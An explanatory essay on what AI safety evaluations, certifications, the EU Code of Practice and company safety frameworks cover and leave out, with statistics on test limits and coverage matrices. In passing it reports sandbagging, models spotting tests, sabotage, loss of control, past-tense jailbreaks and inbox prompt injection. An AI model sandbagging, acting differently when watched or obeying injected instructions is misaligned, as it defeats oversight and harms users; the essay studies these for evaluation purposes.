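# Risk categories that AI safety evaluations and certifications leave out

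## What a safety evaluation and a certificate attest

A safety evaluation is a test or study of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or does under safeguards, done to judge the model's risks. Certification is a formal statement by a separate body that a product or organisation meets a written standard. Both cover only the risks that somebody chose to examine, so a model can pass every test and its maker can hold a valid certificate even though nobody has examined entire categories of risk.

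Suppose a hospital wants to buy an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. The vendor says that the underlying model "passed its safety tests" and that the company that makes the model holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Both claims can be true. The first means that on some date, on some set of tasks, the model's results met a threshold that someone had set. The hospital still doesn't know which risks the tasks concerned, how hard the testers tried, or whether they tested the model in the form that patients will encounter. The second means that an auditor, who may never have used the model, examined how the company manages its AI work and found that it met a published list of requirements.

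### What testers actually do

"Safety tests" can refer to several different activities. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare many models on the same tasks. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they become less useful once most models score near the top, because the scores no longer show which models are better.

In red teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Unlike a fixed benchmark, they can adapt to the model they are testing, but the result depends heavily on the team. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that the findings vary with who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. It also warns that a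 red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low, since testers often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or money.

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then set both the same task. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups. A model might output a lot of alarming information about chemistry but add almost nothing to what a library offers, and a benchmark of chemistry questions would not reveal that.

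In agent tasks, the tester gives the model a goal and tools, such as a browser, a command line or a simulated office, and checks whether it reaches the goal. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) call the resources available to the model "affordances". They advise testers to vary these from almost none to everything that might help, because a model that looks harmless with few resources can look capable with more.

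Any of these methods can end in a result other than a pass. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a risk is a legitimate result of a safety evaluation, so a buyer who hears only that a model "passed" should wonder what the original finding was.

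### Can do, and tends to do

The hospital also needs to know which property the testers measured. Grey and Segerie separate a model's *capability*, meaning what it can do when testers push it to its limit, from its *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do by default. (They add a further property, *control*: whether safeguards still hold when the model itself works to get round them.)

Nearly any modern language model can write a persuasive paragraph of false medical advice, so a hospital cares more about whether the model does so when a frightened patient keeps asking for reassurance, which is a matter of propensity. For weapons, capability matters more, because a determined misuser will push the model as hard as possible and its default behaviour offers limited protection.

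A model can become less reliable with little change in its benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. A hospital might ask its vendor to make a model warmer, and the earlier benchmark results would not reveal any resulting loss of reliability.

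### Why a test gives a lower bound on ability

Seeing a model complete a task shows testers that it can, but seeing it fail tells them much less. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts, too little computing time or the wrong tools. Bringing out a model's full abilities is called *elicitation*, and testers can't tell from a failure alone whether the model or the elicitation was weak. A model can also perform worse in a test than it does elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

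The logic fits in one line. Let *s(e)* be the model's score under a particular set-up *e*, meaning the prompts, tools, computing time and any further training that the testers used. Let *A* be the best score that any possible set-up could bring out. Then

*s(e)* ≤ *A*

for every *e*, because *A* is the maximum over all of them. The measured score is a lower bound on ability, and more effort can raise the bound without ever proving that it has reached *A*. Grey and Segerie put the same asymmetry in words: evaluations can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that the ability is absent. Confusingly, they also describe capability tests as establishing "upper bounds". They mean that the testers aim for the model's maximum, and a reader should not take the phrase for a proven ceiling.

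A benchmark score bounds a model's ability only on the task as set, which may be a poor proxy for the ability named in the benchmark's title. A model can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut, in which case the score overstates its skill. A high score on a "medical reasoning" test therefore shows that the model can score highly on that test, but the claim that it can reason about medicine needs further support.

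A claim that a model "cannot" do something dangerous means in practice that certain people tried to make it do so and failed, so how reliable the claim is depends on how hard they tried.

### No failures in *n* tests

Propensity tests have their own limit, which can be quantified. Even if the hospital's model gave an acceptable answer to all *n* prompts the testers sent, it might still fail at some rate.

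Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that a single one goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual convention is to keep every value of *p* that would produce a clean run at least 5% of the time and to reject the rest, so the largest surviving value solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

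Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With *n* = 300, a spotless record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. With *n* = 10,000 the limit falls to about 0.03%. If the assistant drafts two million replies a year, those limits allow up to 20,000 bad replies and up to 600. The true figure may well be zero. The test simply can't distinguish zero from anything below the limit. (The "95% confidence" describes the procedure: had the true rate been above the limit, a clean run would have turned up less than 5% of the time. It is not a 95% probability that this particular model is below it.)

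That is the good case, in which the tests are independent and resemble real use. Safety tests often fall short on both counts.

Test writers often reword one scenario to make several prompts. If 300 prompts are 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the model responds to all ten wordings the same way, the testers have closer to 30 pieces of evidence than 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%.

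Making test prompts resemble real use is harder still. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training, and they note that requests in languages rare in the training data sometimes get through too. A suite of present-tense English prompts would miss these failures, however common they were. Attackers make the problem worse because they search for prompts that work rather than picking them at random.

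The scoring can also be wrong. If another AI model grades the answers and misses half of the bad ones, a result of no failures means only that the grader detected none, and the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment. Adding prompts does not solve this problem, because even ten thousand observations of a model that recognises the test do not measure how it behaves in deployment.

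### What the certificate covers

The vendor's other reassurance is its certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Separate companies, known as certification bodies, audit applicants against it and issue the certificates. ISO itself doesn't certify anyone, so the common phrase "ISO-certified" is imprecise.

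The certification body may itself be accredited, meaning formally recognized as working to international standards. According to ISO, the accreditor is usually the national accreditation body of the country where the certificate is issued. The British certifier BSI, on its *ISO/IEC 42001* page, describes itself as the first body that UKAS, the British accreditor, accredited for this standard. Accreditation is optional, and a certifier without it isn't necessarily disreputable, but the buyer has one fewer independent check. ISO directs buyers who want to confirm an accredited certificate to the public database IAF CertSearch or to the certification body itself.

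Since July 2025 there has also been a standard for the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, such as requirements on staff competence, conflicts of interest and audit length. Accreditors can assess certification bodies against it. It should make audits more consistent, but it doesn't change what they cover.

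Certifiers audit a management system. ISO/IEC 42001, formally *Information technology* (2023), applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, decide how to treat them, run internal audits and correct what goes wrong. It must also assess the possible consequences of its systems for individuals, groups and societies, so the standard allows a company to take a very broad view of risk.

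The trouble for the hospital is how much the company decides for itself:

- It sets the boundaries of the system under audit, which may take in only part of the company.
- It sets the criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
- It can leave out controls from the standard's reference list if it writes down a justification.
- Its own management approves the risks that remain.

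An auditor checks that the company did all this properly, but the company can still set a threshold that the hospital would find alarming. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for a model. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, similarly objects that the standard does not specify the measurements that would show a given model to be within acceptable risk. MLCommons has an interest here, since it raised the objection while announcing an assurance programme to fill the gap, with Google and Microsoft among its backers, but the text of the standard supports the objection.

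This is how management-system standards are supposed to work. A certificate is decent evidence that someone at the company is responsible for AI risk, keeps records and will face another audit. A hospital has good reason to want that from a supplier, but it is evidence about the company, not the model the hospital is buying. The hospital would learn most from the statement of the certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the controls it adopted and its reasons for leaving others out.

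### A scheme that tests the product

By contrast, testers do prompt the model in AILuminate, a family of MLCommons benchmarks for general-purpose chat systems. They send prompts that invite a harmful answer, a set of AI graders judges each response, and the system receives a grade from "Poor" to "Excellent". AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that MLCommons described the first version at its launch as mainly a measure of propensity.

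The MLCommons website currently gives the benchmark's scope as 12 hazard categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's technical paper, lists four kinds of crime (violent, nonviolent, sex-related, and the sexual exploitation of children) and eight other hazards: indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, misuse of intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

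The hospital will recognise several of these as its own worries, but it also needs to know the benchmark's limits, which MLCommons publishes fairly openly. The safety benchmark covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one response, so it excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction. MLCommons gives bias as an example. Ghosh and colleagues add that the benchmark does not address the cumulative effects of repeated interactions. It therefore does not test what happens when a patient writes to the assistant every night for a month.

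AILuminate's "Good" grade is relative. It means that a system gave between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system, which MLCommons bases on the safest openly available models below a certain size. Only "Excellent" has an absolute threshold, fewer than 0.1% violating responses. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* puts the official test at 1,000 prompts per hazard in each language. By the rule of three, a system that answered all 1,000 health, legal, election and financial prompts without a violation could still have a true failure rate of 0.3% in that category, three times the "Excellent" threshold. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without a violation. MLCommons advises that a good grade indicates a relatively safe system, "not that it is risk free".

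In the same document, MLCommons treats the thing under test as a complete, fixed system, including its filters, its settings and the standing instructions its operator writes. Any change that affects the path from prompt to response makes it a different system for the purposes of the benchmark. The hospital's vendor will certainly have written its own instructions, and may have connected the model to patient records. Strictly speaking, then, the model maker's grade doesn't apply to the product the hospital is buying.

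Some schemes combine the two approaches. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, includes both adversarial testing and an audit of the organisation's controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page lists societal risks among the certification's subjects. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the "Society" part as guardrails against cyber exploitation, misuse of the system and threats to national security, which is a fairly narrow selection of the ways AI might affect a society.

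### What tends to be missing

Every scheme selects risks this way, whether it is a benchmark, a company's own safety framework or the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. These schemes often omit six categories of risk. An *emergent capability* is an ability that was absent or unseen in earlier models or tests and appears with more training, computing or tools, possibly long after the evaluation. *Correlated failure* occurs when several models fail on the same inputs more often than chance would produce, which makes it less reliable to use one model to check another. Some harms appear only at *deployment scale*, when there are so many users, conversations and running copies that a rare fault happens daily or a slight influence reaches millions of people. During *long autonomous work*, an agent can accumulate errors or stray from its instructions over hours or days, and a short test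 ends before these problems begin. *Concentration of power*, a shift of economic, political or military control to few people or organisations, can result from models that work exactly as their makers intended. A *compounding risk* makes other risks more likely or more severe, or builds up from many small harms, so it is hard to notice when evaluators assess risks one at a time.

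## Reading which risks a scheme covers

Most schemes, whether laws, codes of practice, company safety frameworks or certification standards, mention many more risks than they oblige anyone to test. A reader who finds the words "concentration of power" in a forty-page code may conclude that somebody measured it, when the drafters only offered it as an example. It helps to ask of each risk how far the scheme takes it. There are four stages:

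- Named: the risk appears in the text, often near words such as "examples", "consider" or "take into account".
- Assessed: somebody must judge how likely and how severe the harm is, and record the answer.
- Tested: somebody must run evaluations of the model that bear on this risk.
- Given a threshold: at some level of ability or risk, somebody must act, for example by adding safeguards or withholding the model.

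A company can assess a risk without running the model. If it tests the model but has no threshold, nobody has to act on the result. The stages don't always come in order. A company can publish a threshold without saying which test would show that a model has crossed it, which leaves the company to decide when that has happened.

### Working through the EU Code

The EU AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It defines these broadly, as risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

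The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) turned this duty into a procedure. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter is a good text to practise on because it divides risks into several lists, and signatories have different obligations for each.

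Appendix 1.4 has the shortest list. It contains the four *specified systemic risks*, which every signatory must always assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials (CBRN)
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

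Every other risk must pass the selection process in Measure 2.1. The company lists risks that might stem from its model, starting from five broad types in Appendix 1.1 that match the harms in the Act's definition. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk, then decides which are systemic.

Concentration of power comes up at the start of this process, in Appendix 1.1's long list of examples, alongside major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. Signatories "will draw upon" these examples, so a company can't simply ignore concentration of power, but it can consider the risk and then drop it. One of the essential characteristics of a systemic risk in Appendix 1.2 is that it is specific to the capabilities of advanced models. A company could argue, with some plausibility, that power concentrates because of who owns the data centres and who wins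 the government contracts, not because of its model's abilities. If the company accepts this argument in its own assessment, the Code doesn't require it to test for the risk.

For every risk it identifies, the company must gather background information, run state-of-the-art evaluations of the model, work out the pathways to harm, estimate probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. Tests for concentration of power are much less developed than others, such as tests of biology knowledge. A company that identifies this risk therefore takes on a hard research problem, which gives it an incentive to leave the risk out. The main check on that incentive is the Model Report, which each signatory sends to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. The report must describe how the company identified risks of the Appendix 1.1 types. A hospital that wants to know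 why public mental health was left out can ask the model's maker for that passage.

Measure 4.1 covers thresholds. For each specified risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other identified risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit. In both cases the company chooses the threshold, but the Code requires it to justify that choice and to stop if the risks are unacceptable, which can mean keeping the model off the market, restricting it or recalling it.

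Loss of control therefore gets through all four stages at every signatory. With concentration of power, a reader can count only on the naming.

Coverage varies among the other five categories of commonly missing risk. Appendix 1.2 lists deployment scale and compounding as contributing characteristics. A risk may be "reach-dependent", meaning it grows as the model reaches more people, or "compounding or cascading", meaning it can trigger other systemic risks. These characteristics help a company decide whether some other risk is systemic, but they don't oblige it to measure the harm from mass use itself. Compounding gets slightly more coverage because the company must also judge whether the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable, which it can't do honestly if it considers each risk in isolation.

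Appendix 1.3, the list of sources of risk, covers long autonomous work under several entries, including the capacity to operate autonomously, long-horizon planning and the level of human oversight. In its official answers to questions about the AI Act, the European Commission refers makers of models for AI agents to these entries and calls its own thinking on agents "only preliminary". Testers will look at some autonomous behaviour anyway, because loss of control is a specified risk. But a test for loss of control might miss an agent that follows every instruction and slowly fills a hospital's accounts with errors over three days, because its operators could have shut it down at any moment.

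None of the lists include correlated failure, where different models make the same mistake on the same input. The closest entries cover models that collude, conflict or otherwise interact with other AI systems, but correlated failure can happen without any interaction.

The Code handles emergent capabilities through procedure. Signatories must include open-ended testing that looks for "emergent properties", run lighter evaluations at set points during the model's life, and leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment. (Models that resemble one already judged safe get some exemptions.)

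### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Makers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under the Act, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When a journalist asked the Commission in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

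None of this added a fifth specified risk, and attention so far has followed the existing four. The clearest evidence is a November 2026 European Commission notice, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, about the independent experts who advise on enforcement. The panel's initial work covers evaluation methods, cyber risk, CBRN, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". That last topic is the most important to follow because its wording is broad enough to include harms from mass use. The panel also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents.

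The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the duty to assign oversight, ownership, support and assurance for systemic risks inside a company. The guidance is more about how companies assess risks than which ones they assess, so it hardly matters for risks that a company never listed.

Two other developments might eventually widen the coverage. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July meeting with signatories at which the AI Office explained how data on a model's actual use can feed into systemic risk assessment. Such data is the most likely place for harms of scale to show up. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period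 with access much like an employee's. One proposed question for the workshop is which systemic risks this method suits.

Second-hand summaries are a poor substitute for the appendices. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a news agency report of the Commission's announcement, lists the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The list is a fair enough description of the Act, but it would mislead as a guide to the Code because it omits CBRN and includes threats to fundamental rights, which are not among the Code's four specified risks.

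If a vendor says the model's maker "signed the EU code", the buyer also needs to ask which code and which chapters. The more than 180 signatories that Xinhua mentions signed a voluntary code on the AI Act's transparency rules. A separate code for general-purpose models has three chapters, and a company can sign just one. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as of January 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed this code, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta and the major Chinese developers had not signed at all, though the Act still binds them.

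### Reading a company's own framework

Many companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code's minimum standard goes "far beyond current industry practices". A signatory therefore works with two different lists of risks, its own and the Code's.

Take Anthropic. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four threshold categories:

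- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- misaligned models in high-stakes settings, meaning models with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe
- models that automate research and development in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power

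Anthropic's policy omits cyber offence and harmful manipulation, although the Code requires signatories to set tiers for both. Anthropic explains that the policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that the company will use separate documents to address regulations that go further. A reader therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether Anthropic has a cyber threshold, and has to ask for the other documents.

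The category for automated research lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where acceleration could be dangerous. But for now, Anthropic tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and likely to speed up the other fields. The threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The second condition is stricter than it may sound, because it requires two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

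Political power is among the reasons for this threshold, but measuring it doesn't require anyone to estimate who would gain power or how much. A company could also stay well below the threshold while a government used the company's existing models to increase control over a population.

Readers can also check what happens once a model crosses a threshold. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if a major part of the case for proceeding is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger competitors already create. The AI Office is stricter about clauses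 that let a company proceed because its rivals have. CADE reports that the Office told signatories to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

The best single comparison of the other large developers' frameworks is a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. It describes the frameworks as of November 2025.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks as "research categories" for further work. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, and added misalignment as an exploratory area. Meta's framework of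 July 2025 focused on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 had two broad headings, malicious use and loss of control. The Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

A table like this goes out of date quickly. Its Anthropic column describes version 2.2 of the company's policy, which named CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research as the most pressing risks and kept cyber operations under evaluation. Anthropic has since dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its named thresholds and added misaligned models. It published five versions between February and July 2026 and keeps a public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who relies on a framework should record its version number and date, and check that the evaluation used the same version.

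### How a risk gets on the list

Some companies publish the criteria they use to decide which risks to cover. These criteria are worth reading before the list of covered risks because they show which kinds of harm could never qualify.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a tracked risk must meet five conditions. It must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. It must be measurable. It must be severe, which OpenAI puts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be net new, meaning that people could not already do the same thing without frontier AI. And its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Meta similarly requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable.

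Google DeepMind says it chose which risks to cover based on "early research" into the areas most likely to cause severe harm. The Future of Life Institute found no formal method behind that choice and no formal process for identifying risks at xAI.

Anthropic gives its criteria in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first of a regular series on the dangers of the company's models. The main criterion combines the size of a potential harm with its likelihood. Anthropic refers to expected damages, the probability of each harm times its size, summed over all the harms:

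*E* = *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + … + *pₙdₙ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of harm *i* and *dᵢ* is the damage it would do. Sometimes the company makes rough estimates of this sum, and sometimes it reasons informally. AI must also play a clear role beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute, and the scenario must survive a comparison with history, so kinds of attack that have been rare or mild get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Two further considerations can tip the balance. One is whether work on a risk would prepare the company for its other priorities. The other is whether the risk gives little early warning, in which case prevention matters more.

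A risk can qualify under the formula even if it does its damage through other risks. Anthropic gives the example of sabotage by AI models that makes a global catastrophe 50% more likely. If the catastrophe had probability *p* and damage *d*, the sabotage raises its probability to 1.5*p* and adds 0.5*pd* to expected damages, half as much as the catastrophe itself originally contributed. This compounding risk is on the list because somebody did this calculation. A company could in principle do the same for correlated failure, which makes other risks harder to catch.

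The missing categories are less likely to meet the other criteria. Slow harms fit "instantaneous or irremediable" poorly, since a harm that builds up over years can usually be reversed for some of that time, at least in principle. Concentration of power is hard to call "net new", because rulers and monopolists achieved it for centuries without AI. Anyone who wants to include it has to argue that AI changes its cost or scale.

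Schemes can miss harms from deployment scale for a different reason. A fault that costs each of a billion users $200 does $200 billion of damage, which is large enough for OpenAI's severity condition. But no single incident would look severe, so someone searching for a causal path to one great disaster could easily overlook it. A visible, gradual harm also scores low on Anthropic's early-warning factor, on the assumption that people would notice it and respond. Whether they would is uncertain and depends on somebody collecting the data.

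### The schemes side by side

The table shows the furthest stage that each scheme clearly requires for each category. "In part" means the scheme covers some of the category, usually under another heading. "None" means the scheme has no corresponding entry. The last four columns are based on the Future of Life Institute's comparison from November 2025, so newer versions may differ.

| Category | EU Code (July 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (July 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
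|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that appear after testing | Tested | Tested in part, through repeated reports | Tested in part, through red teaming | Tested in part, through early-warning evaluations | Assessed in part, through expert workshops | None |
| Correlated failure | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Harms of deployment scale | Named; threshold for manipulation only | None | None | Threshold for manipulation only | None | None |
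| Long autonomous work | Named; threshold for loss of control only | Threshold for sabotage only | Named, for further research | Named, as exploratory misalignment work | None | Assessed in part, as loss of control |
| Concentration of power | Named | Named; threshold for automated research only | None | None | None | None |
| Compounding risks | Named; overall risk assessed | Threshold for sabotage only; overall risk assessed | None | None | None | None |

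"None" describes only the text of a company's framework, not all of the company's work. Anthropic, for example, studies AI's effects on jobs, the encouragement of users' delusions, and several other subjects outside its framework's four categories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, much like Anthropic, set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the Institute doesn't connect these thresholds to political or economic power in its summary.

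ISO/IEC 42001 would not fit in the table, because under that standard each certified company picks its own risks.

### A short list or a long one

In the same appendix, Anthropic argues for a short list. The company believes that focusing on a few risks produces more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that these safeguards often help with other risks too. The argument has some force because each added risk takes a lot of expert time. Under the EU Code, each identified risk needs its own evaluations, staffed by people with relevant expertise, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of them. At that rate, one team testing four risks in turn needs 80 business days, or 16 weeks. Ten risks would take it 40 weeks, and by then the company may have released another model. Hiring more teams would shorten this if there were enough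 qualified people.

Regulators face the same shortage. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. If they had to check thirty risks for every large model, they would check most of them badly. Measurable thresholds also have some merit, since a company that writes "unacceptable concentration of power" into its framework without any way to detect it has promised very little.

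Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, objected in its comments on the Code's first draft of November 2024 that speculative risks were crowding out documented ones. The dispute is partly about how to treat unknown probabilities. Suppose that one kind of AI-assisted attack would kill ten million people and has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, the same as that of a well-documented harm that reliably kills 1,000. If the probability is really 1 in a million, the expected toll falls to 10. If it is 1 in 1,000, the toll rises to 10,000. The ranking depends almost entirely on a guess, so whoever makes the guess controls which risks are listed.

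The short lists are also less strict about evidence than their defenders suggest. Anthropic calls the development of new chemical and biological weapons an "inherently uncertain threat model" but still treated it as a priority risk. That is reasonable, because the harm could exceed that of the COVID-19 pandemic. But a company that accepts deep uncertainty there needs a reason beyond difficulty of measurement to exclude concentration of power, such as low severity or a better institution to deal with it.

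Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act raised a different objection. In March 2025, they wrote to the Commission to protest that the Code's third draft made it voluntary to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Parliament and the member states had included those harms in the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the legislators argued that a code meant to help companies follow the law should not make part of it optional.

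The final text partly satisfies them. Every signatory must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and must describe to the AI Office how it did so. But only the four specified risks are certain to get a test and a threshold. Hugging Face's worry still applies, because discrimination, a documented harm, is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, and a signatory can leave it out when selecting risks.

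The two sides are arguing about different stages. The cost of tests and the shortage of evaluators are good reasons to set thresholds for only a few risks, but not to consider only a few. A company can take an afternoon to write a page on why it set a risk aside, and a regulator or customer can read it in ten minutes. A scheme can therefore consider many risks and set thresholds for few, which is roughly what the EU Code does. The Code's weak point is the step in between, where a company decides which of the named risks to drop and gives its reasons in a report to the AI Office that a customer may never see.

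## Counting what the tests measure

Even if a scheme requires a company to test for loss of control, the company can run a hundred thousand test questions that are all irrelevant to that risk. To check, someone has to go through the tests and record which risks they concern. The usual tool is a *coverage matrix*, a table with risks as rows and tests as columns that shows which risks the tests cover and how well.

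In an early survey of this kind, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023 and sorted them into six areas of harm. They found a "risk coverage gap", with few or no evaluations for several known risks, especially malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and social and environmental damage. They also warned that the number of evaluations in an area doesn't show how well they cover it.

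### A small matrix

Suppose the hospital wants to check the tests behind its patient-message assistant. It should write down its risks before it looks at any tests, because otherwise it will tend to list the risks that the tests happen to cover. It settles on five. The vendor then supplies four sets of tests:

- a medical exam of 1,000 multiple-choice questions
- 300 single prompts that invite a harmful answer
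- 50 simulated inboxes in which a patient's message hides instructions to the assistant
- 40 conversations in which clinicians tried to make the hospital's own version misbehave

One person reads every item and labels the risk it bears on, if any. A second person labels a sample without seeing the first person's labels, and the two discuss their disagreements. Each cell then gets a count and a grade. "Indirect" means the items only touch on the risk, "direct" means they test for it in an artificial setting, and "in use" means they test for it in the product patients will encounter.

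| Risk | Medical exam | Harmful prompts | Simulated inboxes | Clinicians' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice in one reply | 1,000 indirect | 120 direct | 0 | 25 in use |
| False reassurance over many weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 indirect |
| Leaks of patient data | 0 | 30 indirect | 50 direct | 10 in use |
| Errors that build up in unattended work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drafting model and checking model miss the same error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

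The vendor ran 1,390 tests. Half of the 300 prompts concern weapons, hate speech and other things that aren't on the hospital's list, which leaves 1,240 tests. Of those, 1,145 (92%) are in the first row, but 1,000 of them are exam questions, which measure the model's capability, not its propensity. Excluding the indirect items leaves 205 tests, of which only 35 concern the product as patients will use it. Even if the 25 conversations about unsafe advice were a random sample of real ones and all went well, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%.

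The last two rows are empty. The fourth needs a new test. The hospital could start on the fifth by giving the 120 medical prompts to both models and comparing their mistakes.

### The same exercise with 194,955 questions

The best-known audit of this type is much larger. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took their rows from the EU Code's list of sources of risk: 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Their columns were six benchmarks:

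- MMLU, with 115,700 exam-style questions across 57 subjects
- BBQ, with 58,492 questions about social bias
- CommonsenseQA, with 10,962 questions
- Big Bench Hard, with 6,511 difficult reasoning tasks
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 questions written by experts
- TruthfulQA, with 790 questions that tempt a model to repeat falsehoods

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with every attribute that applied. An attribute applied if the question tested it directly, if a correct answer required it, or if it was the question's main risk.

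On average, the labeller gave 61.6% of a benchmark's questions the label for hallucination (stating false information as fact) and 31.2% the label for unreliable performance. Only 31 questions in the whole collection concerned offensive cyber abilities, 17 CBRN and five autonomy. The labeller found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research, all of which matter for loss of control. It also found none on collusion or conflict between AI systems.

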